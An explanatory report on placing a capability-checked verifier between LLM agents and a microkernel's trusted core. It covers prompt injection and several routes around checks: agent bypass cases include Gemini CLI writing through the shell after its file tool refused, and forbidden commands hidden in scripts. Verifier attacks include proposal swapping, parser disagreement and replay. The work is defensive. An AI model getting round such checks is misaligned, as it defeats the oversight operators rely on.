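# Capability verification of LLM-proposed actions in a microkernel operating system

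## Microkernels, capabilities and language-model agents

Capability verification lets a large language model (LLM) operate a computer without direct control of the machine. In an LLM agent, the model repeatedly chooses the next action based on a goal and the results so far. Such an agent might free disk space, install software or restart a failed service. The agent submits each action as a structured request, called a proposal, which has no effect until a separate service, the verifier, approves it. The verifier forwards approved proposals to a trusted core, which consists of a very small operating-system kernel and the few services that carry out privileged operations. If the verifier refuses a proposal, the agent has to find another way to reach its goal.

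Most parts of such a system are much older than language models and come from research on how to run untrusted programs.

### What a microkernel leaves out

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to memory and devices. All other programs run in user mode and can use the hardware only as the kernel permits. The Linux kernel includes file systems, network protocols and device drivers, and Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, estimates its size at about 20 million lines of source code. An exploitable mistake in any of this code can give an attacker control of the whole machine, because there is no more privileged layer to contain the damage.

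A microkernel keeps only the mechanisms that must run with full privilege and leaves drivers, file systems and policy to separate user-level services. The usual test for what belongs in the kernel comes from *On µ-Kernel Construction* (1995) by Jochen Liedtke, who developed the L4 family of kernels. He admitted a concept only if moving it outside the kernel, where competing versions could coexist, would make it impossible to build some function the system requires. Convenience and speed do not justify inclusion. The concepts that pass are address spaces (the separate regions of memory in which programs run), threads of execution, communication between programs, and unique identifiers. Most memory management can be done outside the kernel, which need only provide operations for handing pages of memory to another program and taking them back. A device driver can run as an ordinary process that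 receives hardware interrupts as messages, and Unix can run as a server on top of the microkernel.

Services in separate address spaces exchange messages through inter-process communication (IPC). To get a file, a program sends a message to the file server, and the kernel delivers the message and returns the reply. The sender chooses what to send, and the receiver chooses whether to accept it and how to interpret it. The kernel supplies identifiers so that the receiver can be sure where a message came from. Liedtke considered cryptography for this purpose but rejected it for messages within one machine, because it would add far too much overhead and be of little use when everyone has to trust the kernel anyway.

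Message passing gave early microkernels a reputation for slowness. Liedtke traced much of the delay to poor construction. On a 50 MHz processor, a call to the Mach microkernel took about 900 cycles, although the hardware needed only 107. The same call took 123 to 180 cycles on his own L3 kernel. *L4 microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016) reports a later 10- to 20-fold improvement in inter-process communication over contemporary microkernels. A design that sends every agent action through an extra service depends on this improvement, though the checks inside that service may well take longer than the messages.

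The main argument for a small kernel is that it reduces the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. (NIST defines the term more narrowly, as the totality of protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy.) The microkernel seL4, whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness, has roughly 10,000 lines. L4 has a few dozen system calls and Linux has more than 300, according to MIT lecture notes. Heiser cites a study of known critical flaws in Linux by his own group, which develops a microkernel. The study estimated that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29 per cent of the flaws and reduced another 55 per cent below the critical level.

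A system with a small kernel can still have a large trusted computing base. If one file server can delete every backup on the machine, the survival of any backup depends on that server, whether or not it runs in the kernel. Developers also have to find or write the services that the kernel leaves out. Heiser compares seL4 to assembly language and advises against building a complex system directly on it.

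### Capabilities and access lists

An operating system needs a record of who may do what. This is usually an access control list, which belongs to an object and names the users or groups that may use it. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks the identity the program runs under against the file's list.

A capability puts the record in the hands of the program that makes the request. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's authorization for the object named on it. In current usage a capability is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the rights its holder has over it. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* add how that kernel prevents forgery: it stores the capabilities in its own memory, and programs can only point to them. (Linux has a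 feature of the same name, which Heiser classes as a kind of access list.)

Access lists and capabilities differ in what a downloaded program can reach when a user runs it on a single file. Under access lists, the program runs with the user's identity, so it can open every file the user can. Under capabilities, the user passes the program one capability for the input file and one for the output location, and it cannot refer to anything else.

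Neither scheme helps if a program can bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore ask for complete mediation, which means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. It follows, they argue, that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that it should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the authority behind it may have changed. Both points recur throughout the design of a verifier. They also recommend that access rest on explicit permission, so that a forgotten case leads to a wrong refusal, which somebody will soon report, rather than a wrong approval, which can go unnoticed for years.

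### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* makes the classic case for capabilities with what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler was kept in a system directory named SYSX, and users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write any file in that directory. The company's billing records, BILL, were in SYSX too. One user gave BILL as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the billing records were lost.

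Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but there were other sensitive files and there would be more. The staff added a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen boolean operators.

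The problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. A name such as BILL identifies a file but grants no permission to use it, so the system applied whatever permission the compiler had. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing records could not have directed the compiler to them.

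This prevents a program from accessing an object on behalf of someone who could not access it themselves, but it does not prevent the program from misusing a capability it legitimately holds. With language models, such misuse is at least as pressing a problem.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop inside a typical agent. When an event arrives, such as a message from the user, the runtime (the ordinary program around the model) combines the session history, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools into a system prompt. The system prompt and the user's message start a list. The runtime passes the whole list to the model and appends the model's output. If the output is a tool call, such as a shell command, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the list and calls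 the model again, until the task is complete or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

The loop, as printed, reads the tool call and executes it without checking authority. The list is also a weak point because it holds the user's instructions next to web pages, file contents and e-mails that strangers may have written, and the model receives all of it as text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data in one shared context.

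Prompt injection exploits this mixture. An attacker places text where the agent will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formalizes this by comparing the agent with a reference agent that always follows its plan. The two behave the same unless the model follows an entry in its context that reads as an instruction. The agent then makes the attacker's request instead of taking the planned step, and the request's arguments may depend on anything in the agent's memory, including secrets.

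An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy that can be misdirected in more ways than the compiler in Hardy's example. The compiler ran fixed code, and the user could misdirect only one write. Injected text can influence both which action the agent takes and which object it acts on, and the agent acts with the authority of the user who started it.

For this reason, several designs treat the model's output as a request that needs approval. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe this output as "proposals rather than commands". They place the model outside the trusted computing base and require deterministic checks before any write, process start or network call. Their architecture is a conceptual design intended to run above Linux or Windows without kernel changes. The reasoning applies even if the model is not malicious, because a model that is nearly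 always right can still fail on an input prepared by an attacker, and nobody can inspect a neural network closely enough to rule that out.

### How much protection agents have today

The broadest survey of current practice is *Ring-0 by Default*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026). They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, covering 19 subsystems, and looked for a counterpart to each in deployed agents.

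| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Present with essentially the same behaviour |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found |
| Mutated | 14 | Present with different behaviour, such as an audit log that the agent can rewrite |

These counts already add up to 116, so the nine mechanisms that the survey marks as "novel" apparently overlap with them. Most of the missing entries are protections: privilege separation, quotas, transactions, and reliable audit.

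Ring 0 is the most privileged mode on common processors, but the title uses the term figuratively, since the agents run in user mode like any other application. Within the agent, there is a single level of privilege, which is the full authority of the user who started it. Some products restrict this authority from outside, without creating a second level inside the agent. For example, OpenAI's Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox in its default mode, and Anthropic's Claude Code prompts for approval.

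Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. One showed a clear failure of complete mediation. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working directory, even in the mode that skips approvals, but a shell command could reach the same path. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved, and the agent was working on its task. In all 45 runs that tested sub-agents, the sub-agent could write outside the working directory exactly when its parent could.

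The survey's totals deserve some caution. Its experiments cover only 25 mechanisms, in specific product versions, with one model and no user present. They confirmed 16 of the 25 verdicts, made 7 more precise and changed 2 from missing to degraded. Another 84 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. The researchers did not measure attack success rates. The count of 65 is therefore an informed judgement, and perhaps a slightly harsh one, since both corrections favoured the agents.

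The conclusion about where a check belongs is better supported. Li and colleagues apply an old standard for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible for the programs it governs to alter, and small enough for someone to show that it is correct. A rule in the prompt fails all three requirements because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the data the rule is supposed to govern. Using a second model as a judge only partly solves the problem. Codex CLI's reviewing model received text that the agent controlled, and the product stored the verdict in a file that the agent could write to.

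### The path of a proposal

In the design this report follows, the agent sends the verifier a signed proposal, and the verifier uses the signature to confirm who sent the request and that nobody has altered it. The verifier then checks the sender's authority, meaning the actions it may cause through its own capabilities or through delegation. Next, it computes the state the action would produce and tests it against the invariants, the conditions the whole system must meet before and after every action. If the proposal passes, the verifier issues a permit, a single-use approval bound to that exact proposal, and forwards the action to the trusted core. If any check fails, the verifier returns a denial with the reason, the system stays unchanged, and the agent begins replanning.

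Related designs use a similar sequence for tool calls. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine either denies a call or issues a signed, short-lived token, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to a tool server. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that converts the request to a standard form, checks its fields and effects, and uses up one capability tied to that request. The paper lists complete mediation among its assumptions. A microkernel can help satisfy that assumption because a program without a capability for the file service cannot send it a message.

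### A constructed example

The following example is hypothetical and nobody has run it. Its numbers are chosen to make the checks easy to follow. Agent M has to raise the free space on a storage volume from 60 GB to 120 GB. The volume holds a cache, an audit log and two snapshots, snap-17 and snap-18, which are backups of the company's payroll data.

| Object | Space freed by deletion | May M delete it? |
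|---|---|---|
| snap-17 (payroll backup) | 40 GB | Yes |
| snap-18 (payroll backup) | 40 GB | Yes |
| Cache | 25 GB | Yes |
| Audit log | Not specified | No |

These two snapshots share no data, so deleting either one frees its full nominal size, whereas real snapshots often share data and free less. The only invariant is that payroll must keep at least one backup.

M needs another 60 GB, and no single deletion M is authorized to make would free enough space. Deleting both snapshots would bring the free space to 140 GB, and M has authority for each deletion. A check of authority alone would allow both and leave payroll without a backup. If injected text led M to propose deleting the audit log, the authority check would reject the proposal before the system checked any invariant.

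The invariant has to apply to the whole system because the two deletions need not come from the same agent. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) discusses two agents that share a budget but see only their own local state. Each can make a spending decision that looks harmless, but together they overspend, which database researchers call write skew. To prevent this, the paper has both agents propose their actions to a component that sees the global state. The same problem could occur on M's volume if a second agent deleted snap-18 while M, still counting two backups, proposed to delete snap-17.

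To catch such cases, the system's state has a version number that increases by one with every change. The version number is 7 when M starts work.

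## Where the verifier sits between the agent and the trusted core

A microkernel already checks every call from one program to another. The verifier is needed to check what the microkernel does not, so this section begins with a single call in seL4.

### A capability-checked call in seL4

Suppose agent M from the storage example runs as a program on seL4. To send the verifier a proposal to delete snap-17, M makes a system call, which in seL4 invokes a capability. According to Heiser, invoking a capability is the only way to perform an operation on a system object. M refers to the capability by a number, since the kernel keeps the capability itself.

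The kernel looks in M's capability space, which consists of one or more tables called CNodes. Each slot is empty or contains one capability, and programs cannot read or write the slots directly. If M passes the number 5, the kernel looks in slot 5 of M's own space, and the call fails if that slot is empty. Slot 5 in another program's space may lead to a different object, so M gains nothing by guessing the numbers that other programs use.

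Here slot 5 contains a capability for an endpoint, the kernel object through which one program calls another. An endpoint does not store messages, so the caller waits until a receiver is ready, and the kernel then copies the message across. A capability for an endpoint can include the right to send, the right to receive and the right to pass on other capabilities with a message. A weaker form of this last right only allows the receiver to reply. M needs the right to send and this weaker right. It must not have the right to receive, because it could then collect proposals that other agents meant for the verifier. The kernel aborts any requested operation that the capability's rights do not cover.

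The kernel delivers a badge along with the message. A badge is a number attached to an endpoint capability when it is created for a particular holder, who cannot change it. The system's startup code might give M a capability with badge 1 and a second agent one with badge 2. Both lead to the same endpoint, so the verifier can wait for all agents in one place and still tell which capability the caller used. M cannot forge the badge because the kernel supplies it separately from M's message.

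A badge identifies a capability, but it doesn't always identify the sender. If M runs three sub-agents inside one program, all their proposals arrive with badge 1. If M could pass its capability to a second program, that program's proposals would also arrive with badge 1, which is a good reason to withhold the right to pass it on. A system that must distinguish between sub-agents or users needs further evidence, such as a signature.

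### What the kernel does not check

When M's call succeeds, the kernel has checked that slot 5 holds an endpoint capability with the right to send. It copies the message words for "delete" and "snap-17" to the receiver without interpreting them, and it would copy a proposal to delete the audit log the same way.

Finer capabilities would catch some of these cases. The storage service could issue a separate endpoint capability for each object that M may delete. M would have one for the cache and one for each snapshot, but none for the audit log, so the kernel itself would stop any attempt to delete the log. M could still delete both snapshots, because neither capability can express a rule about both.

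The kernel also has no obvious place for such a rule. seL4 has ten types of object, including endpoints, threads, address spaces, interrupts and frames of physical memory. Files and backups exist only in the services above it. Heiser's definition of integrity, which the kernel enforces, requires only that nobody modifies data without explicit write access. M has that access, so deleting both snapshots would not violate the definition. The definition doesn't restrict the arguments of an action either, so if M has the right to write to a file, it can save correct data or fill the file with zeros.

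### One endpoint for the agent

The missing check therefore has to run in a program that can interpret proposals, and the agent must have no other route to the trusted core. Capabilities make this easy because the holder cannot tell what kind of object is behind one. In Heiser's example, a designer gives Alice what appears to be a file capability but actually leads to a security monitor. The monitor holds the real file capability, carries out valid requests and ignores the others. The verifier works the same way, except that it answers an invalid request with a denial and a reason.

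For the storage example, the layout could look like this:

| Program | Programs it can call | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Agent M | Verifier, model connection | Its own memory |
| Verifier | Storage service | Record of the system's state |
| Storage service | Disk driver | File-system data |
| Disk driver | None | Disk registers and interrupt |
| Model connection | Network driver | Address of one model provider |

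The kernel, the storage service and the disk driver belong to the trusted core. M's only capability that can lead to a change on the disk is the one for the verifier's endpoint. Injected text cannot change this, whatever it makes the model output.

The verifier uses its own capabilities on behalf of every agent, which makes it a potential confused deputy. It must judge each proposal by the sender's authority and ignore its own ability to, for example, delete an object.

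The seL4 Microkit, a framework for systems with a fixed set of programs, has rules that suit this layout. To prevent deadlock, a program may call only programs of higher priority, so the verifier must have a higher priority than M, and the storage service a higher priority than the verifier. The verifier can reply to M or send it a notification without data, but cannot call it. In the recommended configuration, the time a server spends on a call counts against the caller's share of the processor, so an agent that floods the verifier with proposals uses up its own time.

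### Paths around the verifier

Complete mediation fails if the agent can cause an effect without sending a proposal. It is easy to create such a path by accident with shared memory, which programs often use to transfer data too large for a message. If M and the storage service share the region where the service prepares file data, M can change a file by writing to that region, and the verifier receives no message.

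Sharing a memory region between M and the verifier is safer, but M could put a harmless proposal there, wait until the verifier has checked it, and replace it before the verifier forwards it. To prevent this, the verifier has to copy the proposal into private memory first, then check and forward the copy.

Direct access to a device is a second path. If M could write to the disk controller's registers, it could erase blocks without involving the storage service. Many devices also read and write main memory on their own, so control of a device can give a program access to memory that the kernel would otherwise deny. Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict these transfers if the system configures it correctly.

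Another path is a second endpoint, such as a forgotten debugging channel to the storage service. M's connection to the model is also a second endpoint, and M needs it if the model runs on a provider's servers. This connection gives no access to the disk, but it carries data out of the machine, and the verifier does not check what M sends. The layout therefore protects the disk from unapproved changes but does not keep its contents secret from the model provider.

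The last path is an inherited handle, meaning access that a program receives from whatever started it. On Linux, a new process normally inherits its parent's open files unless the parent closes them or marks them not to be inherited. On seL4, the initial process starts with authority over nearly all resources and then hands out capabilities. A mistake at this stage could leave M with a capability that nobody meant to give it.

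The Microkit controls these paths through a system description file. The designer lists every program, every channel between programs, every memory region with the programs that can access it, and every right to handle interrupts. A compiler translates the file into an exact list of capabilities and generates startup code that distributes them. The framework is meant to prevent any interaction not listed in the file. A reviewer can therefore look for a stray channel, shared region or device in one short document instead of inspecting the hundreds or thousands of kernel objects in even a simple system. Heiser notes that the proofs for this translation are incomplete and apply to an older version of the Microkit, so for now the reviewer also has to trust the tools.

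A description file is a limited safeguard. It shows that M and the verifier share a region, but not whether the verifier copies proposals out of it before checking them. It also fixes the set of programs in advance, so a proposal to start a process could only start a program the designer had already provided for, and a new sub-agent could not get its own channel at run time. Genode, another framework for seL4, allows programs to be added and removed at run time, but Heiser says it has "no assurance story".

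Most agents today are also built for Linux and its tools. seL4 can run Linux in a virtual machine, an isolated environment that runs a complete operating system. The description file can limit that machine to a channel to the verifier and a connection to the model. The verifier then controls what the agent does outside the virtual machine, but the agent can still delete anything inside it that its Linux account allows. Anything that needs protection, such as the payroll snapshots, therefore has to be kept outside.

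A project on an autonomous Boeing helicopter supports this arrangement. The engineers first moved all of its Linux-based software into one virtual machine on seL4, which Heiser says gained nothing in security. They then moved the critical modules into separate components and left only the camera software in a Linux virtual machine. Professional penetration testers had easily broken into the original system, but in the final version they could take over Linux and get no further. This result also comes from Heiser's own account of seL4. In addition, the test was about escaping the virtual machine, whereas an attacker who controls an agent could send the verifier proposals that look legitimate.

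### Designs for a new operating system

Two recent designs also put the check between the agent and a small trusted part of a new operating system. *AgenticOS*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tencent, proposes four layers. The agent runs in an Agent Capsule. The Logic Shutter, which corresponds to the verifier, decides whether to approve the agent's requests. The Semantic Boundary Gateway carries out approved requests to the outside world and keeps the passwords and keys, so the agent never has them. At the bottom, the Ghost Kernel isolates memory, schedules processor time and records cryptographic measurements of each capsule's initial state. It accepts no general system calls from the capsule.

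Before a capsule starts, the agent must submit a manifest listing the documents, network addresses, tools and outputs it needs. A builder called Weaver then assembles an interface containing only the declared operations. If the manifest lists no network addresses, the capsule has no network functions. The design permanently excludes twelve general Unix operations, including `open`, `socket` and `execve`, and replaces them with narrow ones such as reading a declared document or running a unit test.

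The missing functions offer limited protection against the attacker Zhao and colleagues assume, who can run arbitrary code inside the capsule and could try to write those functions. Protection then depends on the restrictions on code in the capsule, the isolation beneath it, and the Logic Shutter, which checks every request against the manifest at run time.

The Logic Shutter also labels data with its source, because a series of individually allowed requests can leak confidential data. For example, an agent might have permission to fetch data, summarize it, write a document and upload the result. The Logic Shutter can use the labels to block the upload or ask for human approval. No single request is at fault in the two-snapshot example either, but data labels would not show how many backups remain.

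AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture, and Zhao and colleagues report no implementation or measurements. They expect a request to have more overhead than an ordinary system call because it may pass between several layers, but they give no estimate.

capOS's *Proposal* for language models and agents draws the boundary in a different place. capOS is a research operating system in which programs hold capabilities, much as on seL4. The proposal splits the agent itself in two. One process runs the model and has no access to the user's files, terminal or login session, and it cannot start programs. A second process, the runner, manages the conversation and holds all the capabilities of the user's session. The model can only name a tool and supply arguments, and the design describes these tool calls as proposals.

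The runner first looks up the tool in the list it gave the model and checks the arguments against the tool's expected format. It then applies one of four permission modes:

- `auto` runs the tool without asking, and is meant for reading.
- `consent` asks the user first, for example before the tool changes a file.
- `stepUp` makes the user authenticate again, typically before destructive actions.
- `forbidden` always refuses.

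If the call passes, the runner uses its own capability to carry it out and returns the result to the model.

This makes the runner part of the trusted computing base, although it also handles web pages, files and model output. The seL4 layout keeps the whole agent loop outside the trusted part. capOS has a second version, for web browsers, that is closer to that layout. Its agent loop runs in the browser and holds no capabilities, while a gateway on the server checks each request and carries it out. The gateway also rejects repeated requests and requests based on an outdated list of tools.

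Neither version has a rule about the state of the whole system. Under the suggested settings, deleting snap-18 would require the user to authenticate again, but whether payroll kept a backup would depend on the user remembering that snap-17 was already gone. The agent runtime is a phased plan. Some groundwork exists, such as starting a program with an exact set of capabilities, but the first phase would only test the runner with scripted tool calls instead of a real model.

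### Checks above and inside a conventional kernel

Few organizations will replace their operating system to run an agent, so other designs keep Linux. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places a security layer between the agent and the existing kernel. The agent is supposed to reach the model, its tools and its stored data only through three adapters. For a tool call, the layer first applies fixed rules and may send unclear cases to a second language model. It then determines which files and network addresses the tool may use, and enforces this list inside Linux with eBPF, a facility for loading small, checked programs into the running kernel. The restrictions also apply to any process the tool starts.

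The arrangement is similar to the seL4 layout, except that seL4 begins from an empty set of capabilities and the designer has to add each path the agent can use. On a conventional kernel such as Linux, an agent started from a user's account can normally read the user's files and may find passwords or access keys among them. Zou and colleagues state that any such path around the adapters makes mediation incomplete, and they leave it to the installer to find and close them all.

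It also matters which process the verifier runs in. Zou and colleagues criticize Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because its checks run in the same process as the agent, where compromised code can alter or skip them. They criticize AIOS, an agent runtime with its own "kernel" and "system calls", for a similar reason: its agents share the kernel's memory and can bypass it. Yet they allow their own layer to run as a library inside the agent's application. They argue that this is safe as long as the agent has no credentials of its own, but that is hard to guarantee if the agent can read the library's memory, where the credentials are held.

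The trusted computing base includes a remote registry of agent identities, the local security layer, the three adapters, the eBPF part of Linux and the language models that judge content and tool calls. The paper describes this base as large and not minimized. Nobody has yet established how well those models withstand deliberate manipulation, and a model inside the verifier brings back some of the uncertainty that the verifier was supposed to remove. Comprehensive measurements of performance and security are still pending.

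*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that checks actions inside the kernel. The agent acts as usual, without submitting proposals, and eBPF programs examine operations such as starting a program, writing a file or opening a network connection. A rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards or only notify the agent. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can require that tests have passed since the last code change before the agent may commit it.

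The main benefit of this placement is that it covers indirect actions. An agent forbidden to run a command can write it into a script and run the script. A check on tool calls may detect only a harmless-looking script, but the kernel handles the forbidden operation itself. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules from real software projects and 190 recorded action sequences, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent. Those three caught almost none of the violations hidden inside innocuous-looking files.

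Many of ActPlane's misses came from badly written rules, which a language model had translated from the projects' instructions. Detection rose to 94.7 per cent after the model revised the rules once. The model was given evidence from the missed cases before the revision, so this figure probably overstates how well the system would do on new cases. In the seL4 layout, the script would not help the agent, because it would run with the agent's capabilities and could reach only the verifier and the model connection.

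ActPlane's overhead is modest. With 32 rules loaded, replaying a recorded agent session took 1.9 per cent longer and compiling the Linux kernel 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed within 8.4 per cent. The median time to open a file rose from 0.58 to 6.92 microseconds with 32 rules and to 13.40 with 100. No rule fired in any of these runs, so the figures leave out the overhead of a refusal. They are also weak evidence about the overhead of a verifier on a microkernel, which has to exchange messages and compute the state an action would produce.

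Zheng and colleagues count only the enforcement engine and the rules loaded before the agent starts as trusted. But they exclude a compromised kernel from their threat model, which puts all of Linux in the trusted computing base under this report's definition. Some effects also escape ActPlane's checks. In a test on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, the unrestrained agent behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The other 28 included harmful chat messages and file contents, which ActPlane does not try to judge, and changes made through a service such as a database. ActPlane had a matching rule for these changes, but the agent reached the same effect by a path that the eBPF programs do not observe.

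| Design | What exists | What it has to trust | What the agent can reach directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier on seL4, as laid out above | seL4 and the Microkit; the layout itself is hypothetical | seL4, the verifier, the storage service and drivers, the startup tools, the hardware | The verifier and the model connection |
| AgenticOS, by Zhao and colleagues | A conceptual design | Ghost Kernel, Logic Shutter, Weaver, gateway, isolation hardware, the source of manifests and policies | Local computation, and declared operations through the Logic Shutter |
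| Agent proposal for capOS | A phased plan with some groundwork done | Kernel, runner or gateway, the service that sets permissions, the loader and its storage driver | No tools; the model can only name them |
| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | An architecture, with measurements pending | Identity registry, security layer, adapters, language-model judges, the host kernel | The three adapters, plus any path the installer has missed |
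| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | A working system on Linux | Enforcement engine, rules loaded in advance, the Linux kernel | Linux system calls, except where a rule intervenes |

### The verifier as a single point of failure

A verifier holds the capabilities for every agent it serves, and it processes input that an attacker may have written. An exploitable mistake in it could give the attacker access to everything its checks protect. If the verifier crashes, none of those agents can act.

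Even if the verifier is a single point of failure, it improves on current practice, where an agent that runs with the user's full authority is already one. A verifier can at least be ordinary code that people review and test. The objection is stronger when one verifier serves many agents that used to have their own narrow permissions, because it then holds more authority than any of them did.

Zhao and colleagues accept that their Logic Shutter is more complex than the kernel beneath it. They propose splitting it into isolated components for files, web requests, network names and models, plus a policy core. They also recommend memory-safe languages and formal verification of the most critical parts. On seL4, each component would hold only the capabilities it needs. An attacker who took over the web component could then misuse the network but would have no capability to delete a snapshot.

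It would also make sense to divide the work by stage. One component could receive proposals and convert them to a fixed format, while holding no capability to the trusted core. This component is the most exposed to malicious input, but a formally verified request parser for seL4 suggests that it can be made very reliable. A second component would decide whether to approve each action, and a third would forward approved actions. The extra messages add little delay. Heiser puts a round trip between two programs on seL4 at about 720 processor cycles on an x86 machine, or roughly a quarter of a microsecond at 3 GHz. The division does not improve availability, since every component on the path has to work before an action can go through.

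The policy core is harder to divide. To protect the last payroll backup, one component has to consider both snapshots, because two components with partial records would be as vulnerable to write skew as two agents with partial views. The decision therefore stays in a single component. Isolation does not correct a wrong decision, so if the policy core approves deleting the last backup, the file component will delete it.

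## Identifying the request and its sender with a signature

Before the verifier can evaluate a proposal, it has to identify the exact request and its sender. Neither is obvious from the model's output, which is only text and can express the same request in many ways.

### One request, one sequence of bytes

The agent's runtime first turns the output into a record with a fixed schema (a list of fields and their types). *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and the systems they act on, divides this work into stages. A parser extracts the parts that affect execution and discards the rest, such as the model's stated reasons. The next stage fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a set order. All later checks use only the resulting record, called the canonical form.

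For M's request to delete snap-17, the canonical form could look like this:

```
{"aud":"verifier-1","exp":1030,"nonce":"n-41","op":"delete","sender":"agent-M","state":7,"target":"snap-17"}
```

The field `aud`, for audience, names the verifier that should receive the request. `exp` is the time the request expires, here 30 seconds after the runtime prepares it at second 1000. The nonce is a value the sender uses only once, and `state` is the version of the system's state that M last received.

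A signature covers the exact bytes of a request, so a valid request fails verification if a relay reorders its fields or adds a space. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which deals with untrusted relays between agents and model providers, therefore has the sender sign a canonical form of the tool calls. It reports no false rejections on the reformatted traffic it tested. Reformatting can also defeat a service that detects repeated requests by comparing their bytes, because the same request with an extra space looks new.

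A worse problem is that two programs can read the same bytes differently. Suppose a proposal contains the field `target` twice, first with the value snap-17 and then with snap-18. One parser may keep the first value and another the last, so the verifier could approve the deletion of snap-17 while the storage service deletes snap-18. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that most pairs of parsers it tested disagree on some inputs. This is a good reason to parse a proposal once and forward the parsed request instead of the original text.

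Designers can use an existing encoding. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON, the text format of the example above. It is an informational document, not an Internet standard. The scheme accepts only a strict subset of JSON and sorts the fields. *AEX* (2026) applies it to signed responses from model providers and does not certify anything without a unique canonical form, such as an object with repeated field names. *AEX* also puts a message-type tag in front of the bytes before signing, so that nobody can pass off a signature on one type of message as a signature on another. *CBCL* (2026), a language for messages between agents, avoids JSON and writes the length of each string before the string itself. Its developers generated one parser from machine-checked proofs and test their faster parser against it.

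A canonical form can also remove too much. In a sample trace from *Faramesh*, three versions of an e-mail request produce the same hash, although one has an extra space at the end of the message body. This is harmless if the system sends the canonical version, but if it sends the original, the e-mail differs from the approved one. A similar mismatch in a file name could select a different file.

### Hashes, signatures and custody of the key

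A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a message of any length into a short digest, and any change to the message almost certainly changes the digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the message.

To make a digital signature, the sender combines the digest with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that digest, but cannot use the public key to produce such a signature.

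The model should never have the private key, because an injected instruction could make it repeat any text it receives, including the key. The agent's runtime can sign the request instead, or ask a separate key service to do so.

On a conventional system, the runtime is a poor place to keep a key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how agents' keys now usually sit in files, environment variables or container memory, where any tool the agent calls can read them too. On seL4, the key service could be a separate program that keeps the key in its own memory. M's runtime would have a capability to call the service but none for that memory. The service could also fill in the sender, nonce and expiry itself. A compromised runtime could still ask the service to sign any deletion, but it could not claim to be another agent or make a request valid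 for a year.

### Verification, step by step

The verifier receives the request and its signature and works through six steps. It stops at the first failure.

1. **Parse.** The verifier copies the message into private memory and parses it once. It rejects a request with a missing, repeated or unknown field, and writes out the canonical bytes of a valid one.
2. **Look up the key.** It finds the named sender's public key in its own registry. It ignores any key that comes with the message, because an attacker could supply a new key and a matching signature.
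3. **Verify the signature.** It computes the digest from the canonical bytes and checks the signature against that digest and the key.
4. **Check the audience.** The request must name this verifier.
5. **Check the expiry.** The time must not have passed, and it must not lie further ahead than the system allows.
6. **Check the nonce.** The verifier rejects a nonce that this sender has used before. Otherwise it records the nonce.

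The verifier checks the signature before the nonce so that it never records a nonce from an unverified message. Otherwise, an attacker without any key could use up the nonces M was about to send. The verifier must also check and record each nonce in one atomic operation, or two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass.

The verifier can discard each nonce when its request expires, which keeps the list short. If a restart empties the list early, requests that have not yet expired could be replayed, so the verifier should either save the list to disk or wait for those requests to expire before accepting more. It should also keep the nonces of requests it denies. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of a denied request could resubmit it until a change in the system made it acceptable.

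In Zou and colleagues' AgentKernel design, only one registry can issue identities, so an agent cannot certify itself. Anyone who controls that registry can create a valid sender, so the registry needs as much protection as the verifier.

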